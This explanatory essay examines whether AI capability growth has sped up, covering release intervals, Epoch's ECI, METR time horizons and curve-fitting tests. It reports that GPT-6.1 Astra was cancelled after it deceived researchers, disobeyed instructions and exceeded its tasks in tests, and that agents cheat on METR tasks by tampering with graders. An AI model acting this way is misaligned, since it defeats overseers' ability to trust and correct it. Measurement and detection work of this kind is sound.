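| OpenAI | DALL-E (January 2021), DALL-E 2 (April 2022), DALL-E 3 (September 2023), GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | 15, 17, 18 |
| Midjourney | V3 (July 2022), V4 (November 2022), V5 (March 2023), V6 (December 2023), V7 (April 2025) | 3, 4, 9, 15 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion (August 2022), 2.0 (November 2022), SDXL 1.0 (July 2023), 3 Medium (June 2024), 3.5 (October 2024) | 3, 8, 11, 4 |

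The intervals between releases did not shorten steadily for any of the three, and Midjourney's grew fivefold. OpenAI did follow its March 2025 generator with GPT Image 1.5 nine months later, though judging by its version number, this was a smaller step. New developers also released models in the meantime. Black Forest Labs, founded by several of Stable Diffusion's creators, released FLUX.1 in August 2024, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, a year later.

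Longer intervals between releases don't show that image models improved more slowly. Midjourney also released intermediate versions such as 5.1, 5.2 and 6.1, and a company can save up improvements for a larger release. The ECI covers language models, so it can't be used to measure how much image models improved with each release.

### Chips, phones and browsers

Other industries show how little a release schedule reveals about progress. For years Intel introduced a new chip-making process about every two years, and each one roughly doubled the number of transistors that fitted in a given area. That interval is about 15 times as long as the median ECI lead. After Intel's 14-nanometre process of 2014, the next one took about five years to reach large-scale production. In this case the longer interval did reflect an engineering problem, because Intel couldn't sell chips made with the new process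 until the process worked in its factories.

Apple has released a new iPhone every year since 2007, whether the model brought a large improvement or just a slightly better camera.

Browsers changed their release schedules most abruptly. Mozilla took more than six years, from November 2004 to March 2011, to get from Firefox 1 to Firefox 4. It then adopted a six-week cycle and released versions 5 to 9 between June and December 2011. Each new version contained less, because Mozilla had stopped holding finished features back for a big release, so the faster schedule did not mean that Firefox was improving ten times as fast. Google moved Chrome from a six-week cycle to a four-week cycle in 2021.

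New browser versions come out every four weeks, more often than new ECI records, which are set every seven weeks. If "pace" means only how often a better version arrives, generative AI's pace has clear precedents.

### Why intervals can shrink without faster progress

The pace on a capability scale is the average gain per record multiplied by the number of records per year. From Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5, new models set about seven ECI records a year, with an average gain of about 2.25 points, so the frontier rose roughly 16 points a year. If the same developers had released twice as many models with half the gain in each, the intervals between records would have halved, but the pace would have been the same.

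More developers can make record-setting releases more frequent without speeding up progress. Suppose one company releases a model every January that scores 12 points higher than its last. If three equally good companies also release models yearly, but in April, July and October, a new record comes every three months instead of every twelve. Each record is only three points higher than the one before, so the best score still rises by 12 points a year.

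The number of serious competitors has grown. In Epoch's table, no other company had a model within ten points of GPT-4 by June 2023, while seven other developers were within ten points of Fable 5 by August 2026. The growth in competitors explains much of the crowded news cycle, and probably the rush of image generators in 2022. It explains less of the pace of ECI records, because OpenAI set 12 of the 17. If only OpenAI's models are counted, the median gap between records after GPT-4 Turbo is 57 days, compared with 48 for the whole field. Rivals' models therefore shortened the median gap by only nine days, though competition may have pushed OpenAI to release sooner.

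Smaller improvements matter more for release frequency. In a recent example from outside the ECI, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's releases continued to accelerate with Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly more intelligent than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Lower cost can make a model worth releasing. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A count of releases treats such savings the same as a large gain in ability, and the ECI doesn't include cost.

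Developers can also make several products from one base model, the general model produced by the long and expensive first stage of training. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 uses the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a safeguard blocks Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, so a small part of its Fable 5 results came from the older model.

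An update that shares a base with an earlier model can still be a substantial advance. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base as V3 and released it 25 days after V3, yet R1's ECI is 6.6 points higher. DeepSeek could release R1 so soon because it didn't have to repeat the first stage of training, and the improvement came from new reasoning training.

Tracking only base models is one way to separate the two kinds of work. Zvi reports in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. This method would add no new data point when a company retrained an old base model, but it would also miss advances like R1's.

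### How frequent releases affect a fitted trend

Frequent releases can do more than create an impression of speed. They can bend the data that researchers use to measure it.

More frequent releases can make steady progress look faster. In a hypothetical example, a developer's best internal model improves by exactly 12 points a year. The developer releases a model scoring 0 at the start, one scoring 12 after a year and one scoring 24 after two years. During the third year it releases a model every month, each one point better than the last. Because the best available score stays flat between releases, its daily average is 0 in the first year, 12 in the second and 29.5 in the third. Measured by these averages, progress seems to have quickened from 12 points a year to 17.5.

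With yearly releases, the public score lagged up to 12 points behind the laboratory's score. Monthly releases nearly closed that gap, so the public score rose faster while it caught up. This looks like acceleration, although nothing that happened in the laboratory caused it.

Interpolation corrects for this by joining each record to the next with a straight line instead of a flat step. In the example, the interpolated line averages 6, 18 and 30 points in the three years, a gain of 12 points each time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses interpolation for this reason. Epoch also measured its forecasting errors day by day, because counting them release by release would give a month with three releases three times the weight of a month with one.

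Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 on 20 June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 on 12 September. On 1 August, halfway between those dates, the staircase is at 130.0 and the interpolated line is at 133.3, but no publicly available model scored 133.3 that day. Interpolation assumes that capability grew evenly between the two releases, so it also smooths out any real overnight jump.

Joining record scores with straight lines doesn't remove the effect of luck either. Every ECI score contains some error, so a model can set a record partly because it scored a little too high by chance. More releases mean more chances for that to happen.

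To test whether AI has accelerated, Epoch ran its analysis four ways: with records only, with the daily staircase, with daily interpolation, and with the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held in all four, so the acceleration it reports is not just a product of how often companies release models.

### Delayed and cancelled models

All of these counts treat the day a model was released as the day its capabilities arrived, though the two have always differed somewhat. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it to the public. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after o1's release date in Epoch's table, and released a revised version the following April. Using o3's announcement date instead of its release date cuts o1's lead from more than three months to three days.

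A constant delay would do no harm. If a developer has two models ready on dates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and holds them back for *d*₁ and *d*₂ days, then

release interval = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) + (*d*₂ − *d*₁).

If a company spends the same time on safety checks for two finished models, the gap between their releases equals the gap between the dates they were ready. Longer checks on the second model can make development look slower than it was. For example, if the models are ready 60 days apart and the company holds the first for 20 days and the second for 50, the releases come 90 days apart.

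In 2026 the delays became less regular. In April Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged almost as capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI then needed US government clearance before it could release GPT-5.6 in July, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. In the autumn Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon before users could try it, so the date recorded for it depends on whether people count announcements or public access. Zvi's *AI #192* noted that Carbon already topped Artificial Analysis's index and looked like a large leap over Gemini 4 Argon, which was only two weeks older.

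The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI reportedly canceled over deceptive behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. According to the report, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites *The New York Times* for the same decision.

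Cancelling a model lengthens the measured time between releases, because two intervals become one. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the next publicly released Astra model was GPT-6.2, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in between, those 75 days would have been two intervals averaging 37.5 days. The cancellation would not be visible in a count of all OpenAI's models, because the company still released the smaller 6.1 models, Sol and Terra.

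Part of the 75-day wait may reflect slower work, not just the cancellation. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported in September that OpenAI had decided in August to slow its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. The next Astra model did not clearly advance the frontier when it arrived. Zvi's *AI #195* put it level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Outsiders would need dated internal test results from OpenAI to know how capable its best model was in October.

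## What the capability scales measure

The number of releases doesn't show how much better each new model is. The best percentage score on one hard test is also a poor measure of the pace of progress, as two results from September 2026 illustrate.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. This rise of about 79 points a year can't be used to predict the following year's progress, because only 2.4 points were left. The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so some of the rise may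 be due to the corrections.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave it two scores, each from a different harness (the software that gives a model its task and tools and manages its memory). The model scored 62.7% with the harness ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that had memory features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to use when comparing models. The 37-point gap between the two scores is larger than the 30.2% scored by July's leading model, Claude Opus 5.

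Researchers who want to compare models over several years therefore prefer scales without a fixed maximum. Most of the evidence in arguments about pace comes from two such scales, the ECI and the 50% time horizon.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), adapts an idea from educational testing called item response theory. Test designers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale, and a slope, *α*, which psychologists call its discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them as follows:

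expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59%. On the original ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same improvement should take it from 25% to 72%. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

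The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided other models connect them. Here are some invented scores on two tests with the same slope.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | – | 73% |

If the slope is 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below a test's difficulty, 73% puts it one unit above, and 88% puts it two units above. The old model is one unit below the easy test and the middle model is two units above it, so the middle model is three units ahead of the old one. The middle model is also one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder than the easy one. The new model is one unit above the hard test, which puts it two units ahead of the middle model and five ahead of the old one, although the old and new models have no test in common.

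These units have no natural size or zero point, so Epoch fixes both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If those were the middle and new models in the example, two units would equal 20 points and the old model would score 100. A different pair of anchors would change every number without changing which of two gaps is larger. An earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7.

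The real calculation has to estimate every benchmark's slope and difficulty at once, from scores that contain errors. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41, and most models have scores on only some of them. A limited number of shared tests therefore link old models to new ones, and an odd result on one of those tests can shift the estimates for a whole group of models.

In 2026 Epoch revised the index with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best guess. The core formula is still the one above. A model's ECI is now the mean of its range, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval alongside it. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic test can count for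 less than a consistent one.

The revised ECI calculation uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power, so any steady rise in scores over time is not built into the method. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment to make the tests comparable. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would not count towards its four. The index can remain useful after any one benchmark becomes too easy, but only if people keep writing tests that the best models partly fail.

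The formula converts percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This removes the ceiling on scores but makes those near 100% very sensitive to a handful of answers. On the log-odds scale, FrontierMath's rise from 5% to 97.6% is 6.6 units and the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is 6.4, so a change of harness appears to match fourteen months of progress in mathematics. If the higher ARC-AGI-3 score had been 99.5% instead of 99.9%, the gap would have been 4.8 units.

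### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates from experts or times from quality checks.

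An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with a harness that METR has chosen after trials on a smaller set. METR checks the runs for cheating and plots success against the logarithm of task length. Through these points it fits a logistic curve that falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

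The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Those two points fix the curve, with a *β* of about 0.41, and imply success rates of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. The model's reliability fell gradually over a very wide range of task lengths, with no sharp limit at five hours, and its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

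A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the time an AI can work on its own, but AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. In METR's analysis of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

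The people METR times also start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would, so someone who knew it would often be faster. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, which most paid work lacks.

The time horizon and the ECI are mathematically similar, since both apply a logistic curve to the difference between ability and difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from how AI models perform, while METR measures it by timing people.

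### No natural unit of capability

This difference matters because any claim about acceleration depends on the size of the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no proper unit. Lewis thinks that no measure of AI is an interval scale, meaning one on which every unit stands for the same difference, as every degree does on a thermometer. A higher score usually means a better model, but we can infer little from the size of the gap about how much better it is.

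Any conversion that keeps models in the same order (a monotone transformation) would then be equally legitimate. Some of these conversions turn steady progress into acceleration, or acceleration into a slowdown. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons for four models that illustrate this.

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | log₂ of minutes | log₂ of the previous column |
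|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 | 5.3 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 180 | 7.5 | 2.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 720 | 9.5 | 3.25 |

All three columns rank the models identically and contain the same information, but they show different trends in the pace of progress. Measured in minutes, the horizon grew by 1.7 a month between the first two models, 17.5 a month between the next two and 90 a month between the last two, so the rate of progress rose more than fiftyfold. The fourth column counts doublings from a one-minute task. Its monthly gains are 0.16, 0.27 and 0.33, so progress roughly doubled in speed. In the last column, the monthly gains are 0.067, 0.062 and 0.057, so progress slowed.

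Nobody uses the last column, and it has no obvious meaning. Lewis argues that the column in minutes is not obviously the right one either. METR later estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At 80% reliability, the step would be 40% as large as all the progress before it.

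Lewis suspects that the curve is exponential at least partly because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might need an hour for a problem that would take a less trained person weeks of study, but few would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. On this view, the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to what people mean by ability, so a steady doubling of the time horizon represents steady improvement. He grants that this intuition may be wrong, since human eyes and ears also compress large differences in light and sound.

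He also finds that METR's results look much less dramatic as plain scores. Each extra 6% of the tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* likewise argues that accuracy alone would produce the familiar trend. This follows largely from how the task lengths are spaced. On a test with equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes, a model that masters one more length gains 10 percentage points and doubles its horizon. The choice of tasks makes the relation between score and horizon exponential, but it doesn't determine how quickly models master longer tasks, or whether they get past eight minutes at all.

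The ECI has a similar problem because its logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% equal to one from 88% to 95% on all benchmarks with the same slope. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. He considers this a minor flaw in practice. ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the overall picture hardly depends on the exact spacing.

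He is more worried about how people choose benchmarks. Designers write tests that distinguish between the models available at the time, and companies train models for the skills that the tests cover. If most new tests cover coding, the index increasingly measures coding, and models that are good at it will seem to move further ahead of the others. The formula can adjust for a new benchmark being harder or having a steeper slope, but it can't easily adjust for the benchmark measuring something slightly different.

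### How far prediction and outside meaning help

One defence of the ECI is that Epoch's curves can use it to predict a model's score on every benchmark in the index, including those the model has not taken. A related statistical method used results on only 16 test items to predict results on 112 other benchmark tasks, with an average error below seven percentage points. Such predictions would be impossible if models' abilities on different tests were unrelated, so a general score does measure something real.

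Good predictions don't show that equal differences in ECI represent equal differences in capability. Suppose we replace every ECI value *C* with 2^(*C*/10). Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves from 130 to 8,192 and GPT-5 from 150 to 32,768. If the formula converts these numbers back before calculating an expected score, every prediction stays the same. But the frontier's recent gain of 14 points a year becomes growth by a factor of 2.6 a year.

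The ordinary ECI has the simpler formula. That would be a strong argument for its spacing if all benchmarks followed the same curve, differing only in difficulty and slope, because most other scales would then distort some of the curves. Lewis doubts that benchmarks are so uniform. Epoch could partly test this by refitting the index with several different curves, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, and checking whether an apparent change of pace remains.

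The ECI and the time horizon also agree. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in task length each year. Lewis concludes that the ECI's gentle straight line and the time horizon's steep curve show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. Their agreement makes a gross error in either measure less likely, but it doesn't establish which axis to use. Both measures also rely heavily on coding and reasoning tests, so they could share a bias.

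Time horizons are easier to defend because an hour of work means something outside the test. If an employer could once give an AI model one-hour programming tasks and can now give it two-hour tasks, the length of those tasks has doubled, however "capability" is defined. The claim that this length has started doubling twice as fast is therefore a claim about the world, and METR's data can support or refute it.

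A task's measured length still depends on whom METR times. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code. Timing only insiders could therefore turn a ten-hour horizon into a one-hour one. This affects the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. If insiders did every task in a tenth of the time, all horizons would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. It would change if the insiders' advantage were greater on long tasks than on short ones. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths, which is some reason to trust the growth rates more than the horizon lengths.

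The objection therefore defeats the claim that "AI capability is accelerating", but not the claim that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling faster than before. The claim that ECI growth has sped up is also precise enough to be true or false of the index, but its importance depends on Epoch's assumption that equal numbers of points represent equal amounts of progress.

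### Where METR's tasks run out

METR can estimate a model's horizon accurately only if the model fails many of the tasks. Lee explains that easy tasks give a lower bound on a model's ability and hard ones give an upper bound. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks.

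METR estimates that model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure is 5 hours, the horizon grew by 0.12 doublings a month after GPT-5, the slowest rate of the three periods in the earlier table. If it is 66 hours, the horizon grew by 0.74 doublings a month, by far the fastest. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artefact, and he quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

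Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the longest tasks in the collection. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. One of the original study's main authors had already warned in a January post for METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

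A model's measured time horizon can fall by hours when the model becomes more reliable at easy tasks. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. Removing those failures makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

When METR added Claude Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus thought that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success rate, and that plenty of room was left at 80% or 95%. He has a good case at 80%, where Naam puts Mythos's horizon at about four hours, well within the range of the tasks. Measuring the horizon at much higher success rates is difficult. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could then distort the result.

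Cheating is harder to deal with than a shortage of long tasks. An agent may earn a passing grade without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that grades it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find such runs, and then has to decide how to score them. Counting them as successes rewards cheating, but counting them as failures lowers the model's time horizon even if it could have done the task honestly.

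In June 2026, METR estimated 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating. The lowest and highest estimates are more than 4.6 doublings apart, a wider gap than the one between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the table. Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6, released several months earlier, if the lowest estimate is used, while the highest is more than twenty times the Opus 4.6 figure. METR considers none of the Sol estimates robust, so they are of little use for deciding whether progress sped up.

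The ECI depends less on any one test, but the faults of all its tests still affect it. Epoch acknowledges that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that the makers of downloadable models do so more aggressively. Epoch also relies partly on scores that developers publish themselves and may have chosen selectively. To limit these problems, it runs its own benchmarks and collects results from independent leaderboards.

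METR is also looking for other measures. On 20 November 2026 it published an update on measurement, with a new index. It has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget in dollars at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more with a smaller budget, and the person achieves more with a larger one. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on labour for each 1% gain in speed, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It then let six AI models work on the problem, with up to $10,000 for each run.

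The results ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Contestants can keep looking for savings, so the task does not saturate as a list of pass-or-fail problems does, and dollars have meaning outside the test. But the figures come from a single project that people had already optimized heavily, and a growth rate is hard to calculate when the earlier models' results are zero.

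## Whether capability growth sped up in 2024

On both the ECI and METR's time horizon, the frontier has risen faster since 2024 than before. This may not reflect a change in the underlying trend, because irregular releases and errors in scores can make even steady progress look faster at times. To test for a change, researchers fit different curves to past results, look for the date at which a change in slope fits best, and compare how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit.

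### How to test for acceleration

Suppose a developer scores its best model every six months and gets 0, 4, 8, 12, 20, 28 and 36. A line that bends at the fourth score passes through all seven points, which no straight line can do. A better fit alone doesn't prove that growth sped up, because a bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one, and chance patterns in real data nearly always let it fit better. Statisticians therefore often compare curves using AIC or BIC, which combine the size of a curve's errors with a penalty for each estimated number. They prefer the curve with the lower total.

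Forecasting is a harder test, because a curve that has bent to fit a chance pattern does badly when the pattern doesn't continue. Using only the first four scores, both curves predict 16 for the fifth, which is 4 points too low. The researcher then refits both curves after adding each new score. The single line predicts 23 for the sixth score and 31 for the seventh, but the true values are 28 and 36. The bent line predicts both exactly. Over the three forecasts, its average error is 1.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the single line. Statisticians call this method expanding-window cross-validation, because each forecast uses more data than the last.

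### Epoch AI's breakpoint

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the highest ECI score rose between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 149 models released in that period, it used the 17 that had the highest score of any model when they came out. It fitted two straight lines meeting at each of 5,000 possible dates and chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The highest score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

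The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, where lower is better, against 48.8 for a single straight line. On BIC, where lower is also better, it scored 47.0 against 50.4. The AIC figures favour a bend by about 13 to 1. Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 frontier models, and the bent line scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its start.

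Even the latest of those dates is before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Reasoning training could still explain the speed-up, because Epoch's method may have dated the breakpoint too early. The method required the two lines to meet, so if the frontier jumps and then climbs faster, the steeper line has to begin before the jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Those lines are about 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, at 137.3 and 132.6, and they cross in early February if extended backwards, seven months before the release. An estimated breakpoint in April is therefore compatible with a speed-up that began in September.

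The early data are a bigger weakness. In Epoch's table, only six of the 17 frontier models came out before the break, and four of those were released before 2023. Epoch normally leaves such old models out of the index because they have so few benchmark scores, but it relaxed its rules to include them here. The interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, runs from 82 to 110. If the scores are taken at face value, the frontier rose 14.6 points in the 97 days between Gopher and GPT-3.5 and just under 8 points in the next two years, so "8 points a year" describes neither period well.

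In its short summary of the result, Epoch AI advises caution with all pre-2023 ECI estimates. It also found that excluding models from that period did not substantially change its conclusions. But without those models, the slower rate depends largely on the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when the highest score barely rose.

### Eight curves and four measures

Progress could speed up at a single point, as in a line with one bend, or gradually. The breakpoint study did not compare the two. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves. In their formulas, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

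| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Line with at most one break | Two segments, or one if a break does not improve the fit enough | A change of pace on a date found by the fit |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | A pace that rises very gradually |
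| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | A rising pace, more sharply so for larger *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Progress that becomes infinite on a certain date |

Epoch fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2. If the logarithm of the time horizon followed the exponential curve, the time horizon's doubling time would keep shrinking.

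Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it began with the models released by June 2024, predicted the later scores, added the next observation and repeated the process. It measured errors at several forecast horizons but mainly used six months, because that is long enough to be a real forecast and short enough for the few years of data available. To check how robust each result was, it left out one observation, or a tenth of the daily values, at a time and saw whether a different curve predicted best.

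Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts of the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This broad result held for all four of Epoch's ways of preparing the data, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The evidence favours some acceleration over none, but it can't establish the exact growth rate or show whether the pace rose once or keeps rising.

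On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on these conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. AI companies have targeted both subjects, and computers can check the answers automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in areas where answers are harder to check. The three measures are also not fully independent, because FrontierMath problems count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

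Cross-validation also has a limit whatever measures are used, because the people who choose which curves to fit have already seen the later scores, even though the curves are fitted without them. In June 2024 nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out. Separate lines describe what happened well, and they predicted well once some reasoning models were available, but nobody could have used them to foresee the change.

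The term "reasoning model" also describes the cause of the speed-up only loosely. Over the same few months, developers began using much more computing power when models answer questions and relied more on reinforcement learning, and Epoch's data can't separate the effects of these changes. Some of the speed-up also came from models that Epoch does not class as reasoning models, since their trend line rises by about 11 points a year when GPT-4 is excluded, compared with 6 when it is included.

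### How METR's doubling times depend on the window

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled around every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave three doubling times based on the enlarged set of tasks: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. (METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the longest period combines old and new results.)

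Measured growth is faster from later starting dates, as one would expect if progress had sped up. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196 days. But METR calculated that interval by resampling tasks and attempts, so it does not account for the choice of starting date. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster.

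The same problem arises when comparing individual models. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. The horizon doubled 4.1 times in those 713 days, or once every 174 days. 273 days later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, another 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Growth appears to have sped up by about half.

The table repeats the calculation with METR's old tasks, and with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023.

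| Window | Days | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 211 days | 174 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 476 | 175 days | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 115 days | 113 days |

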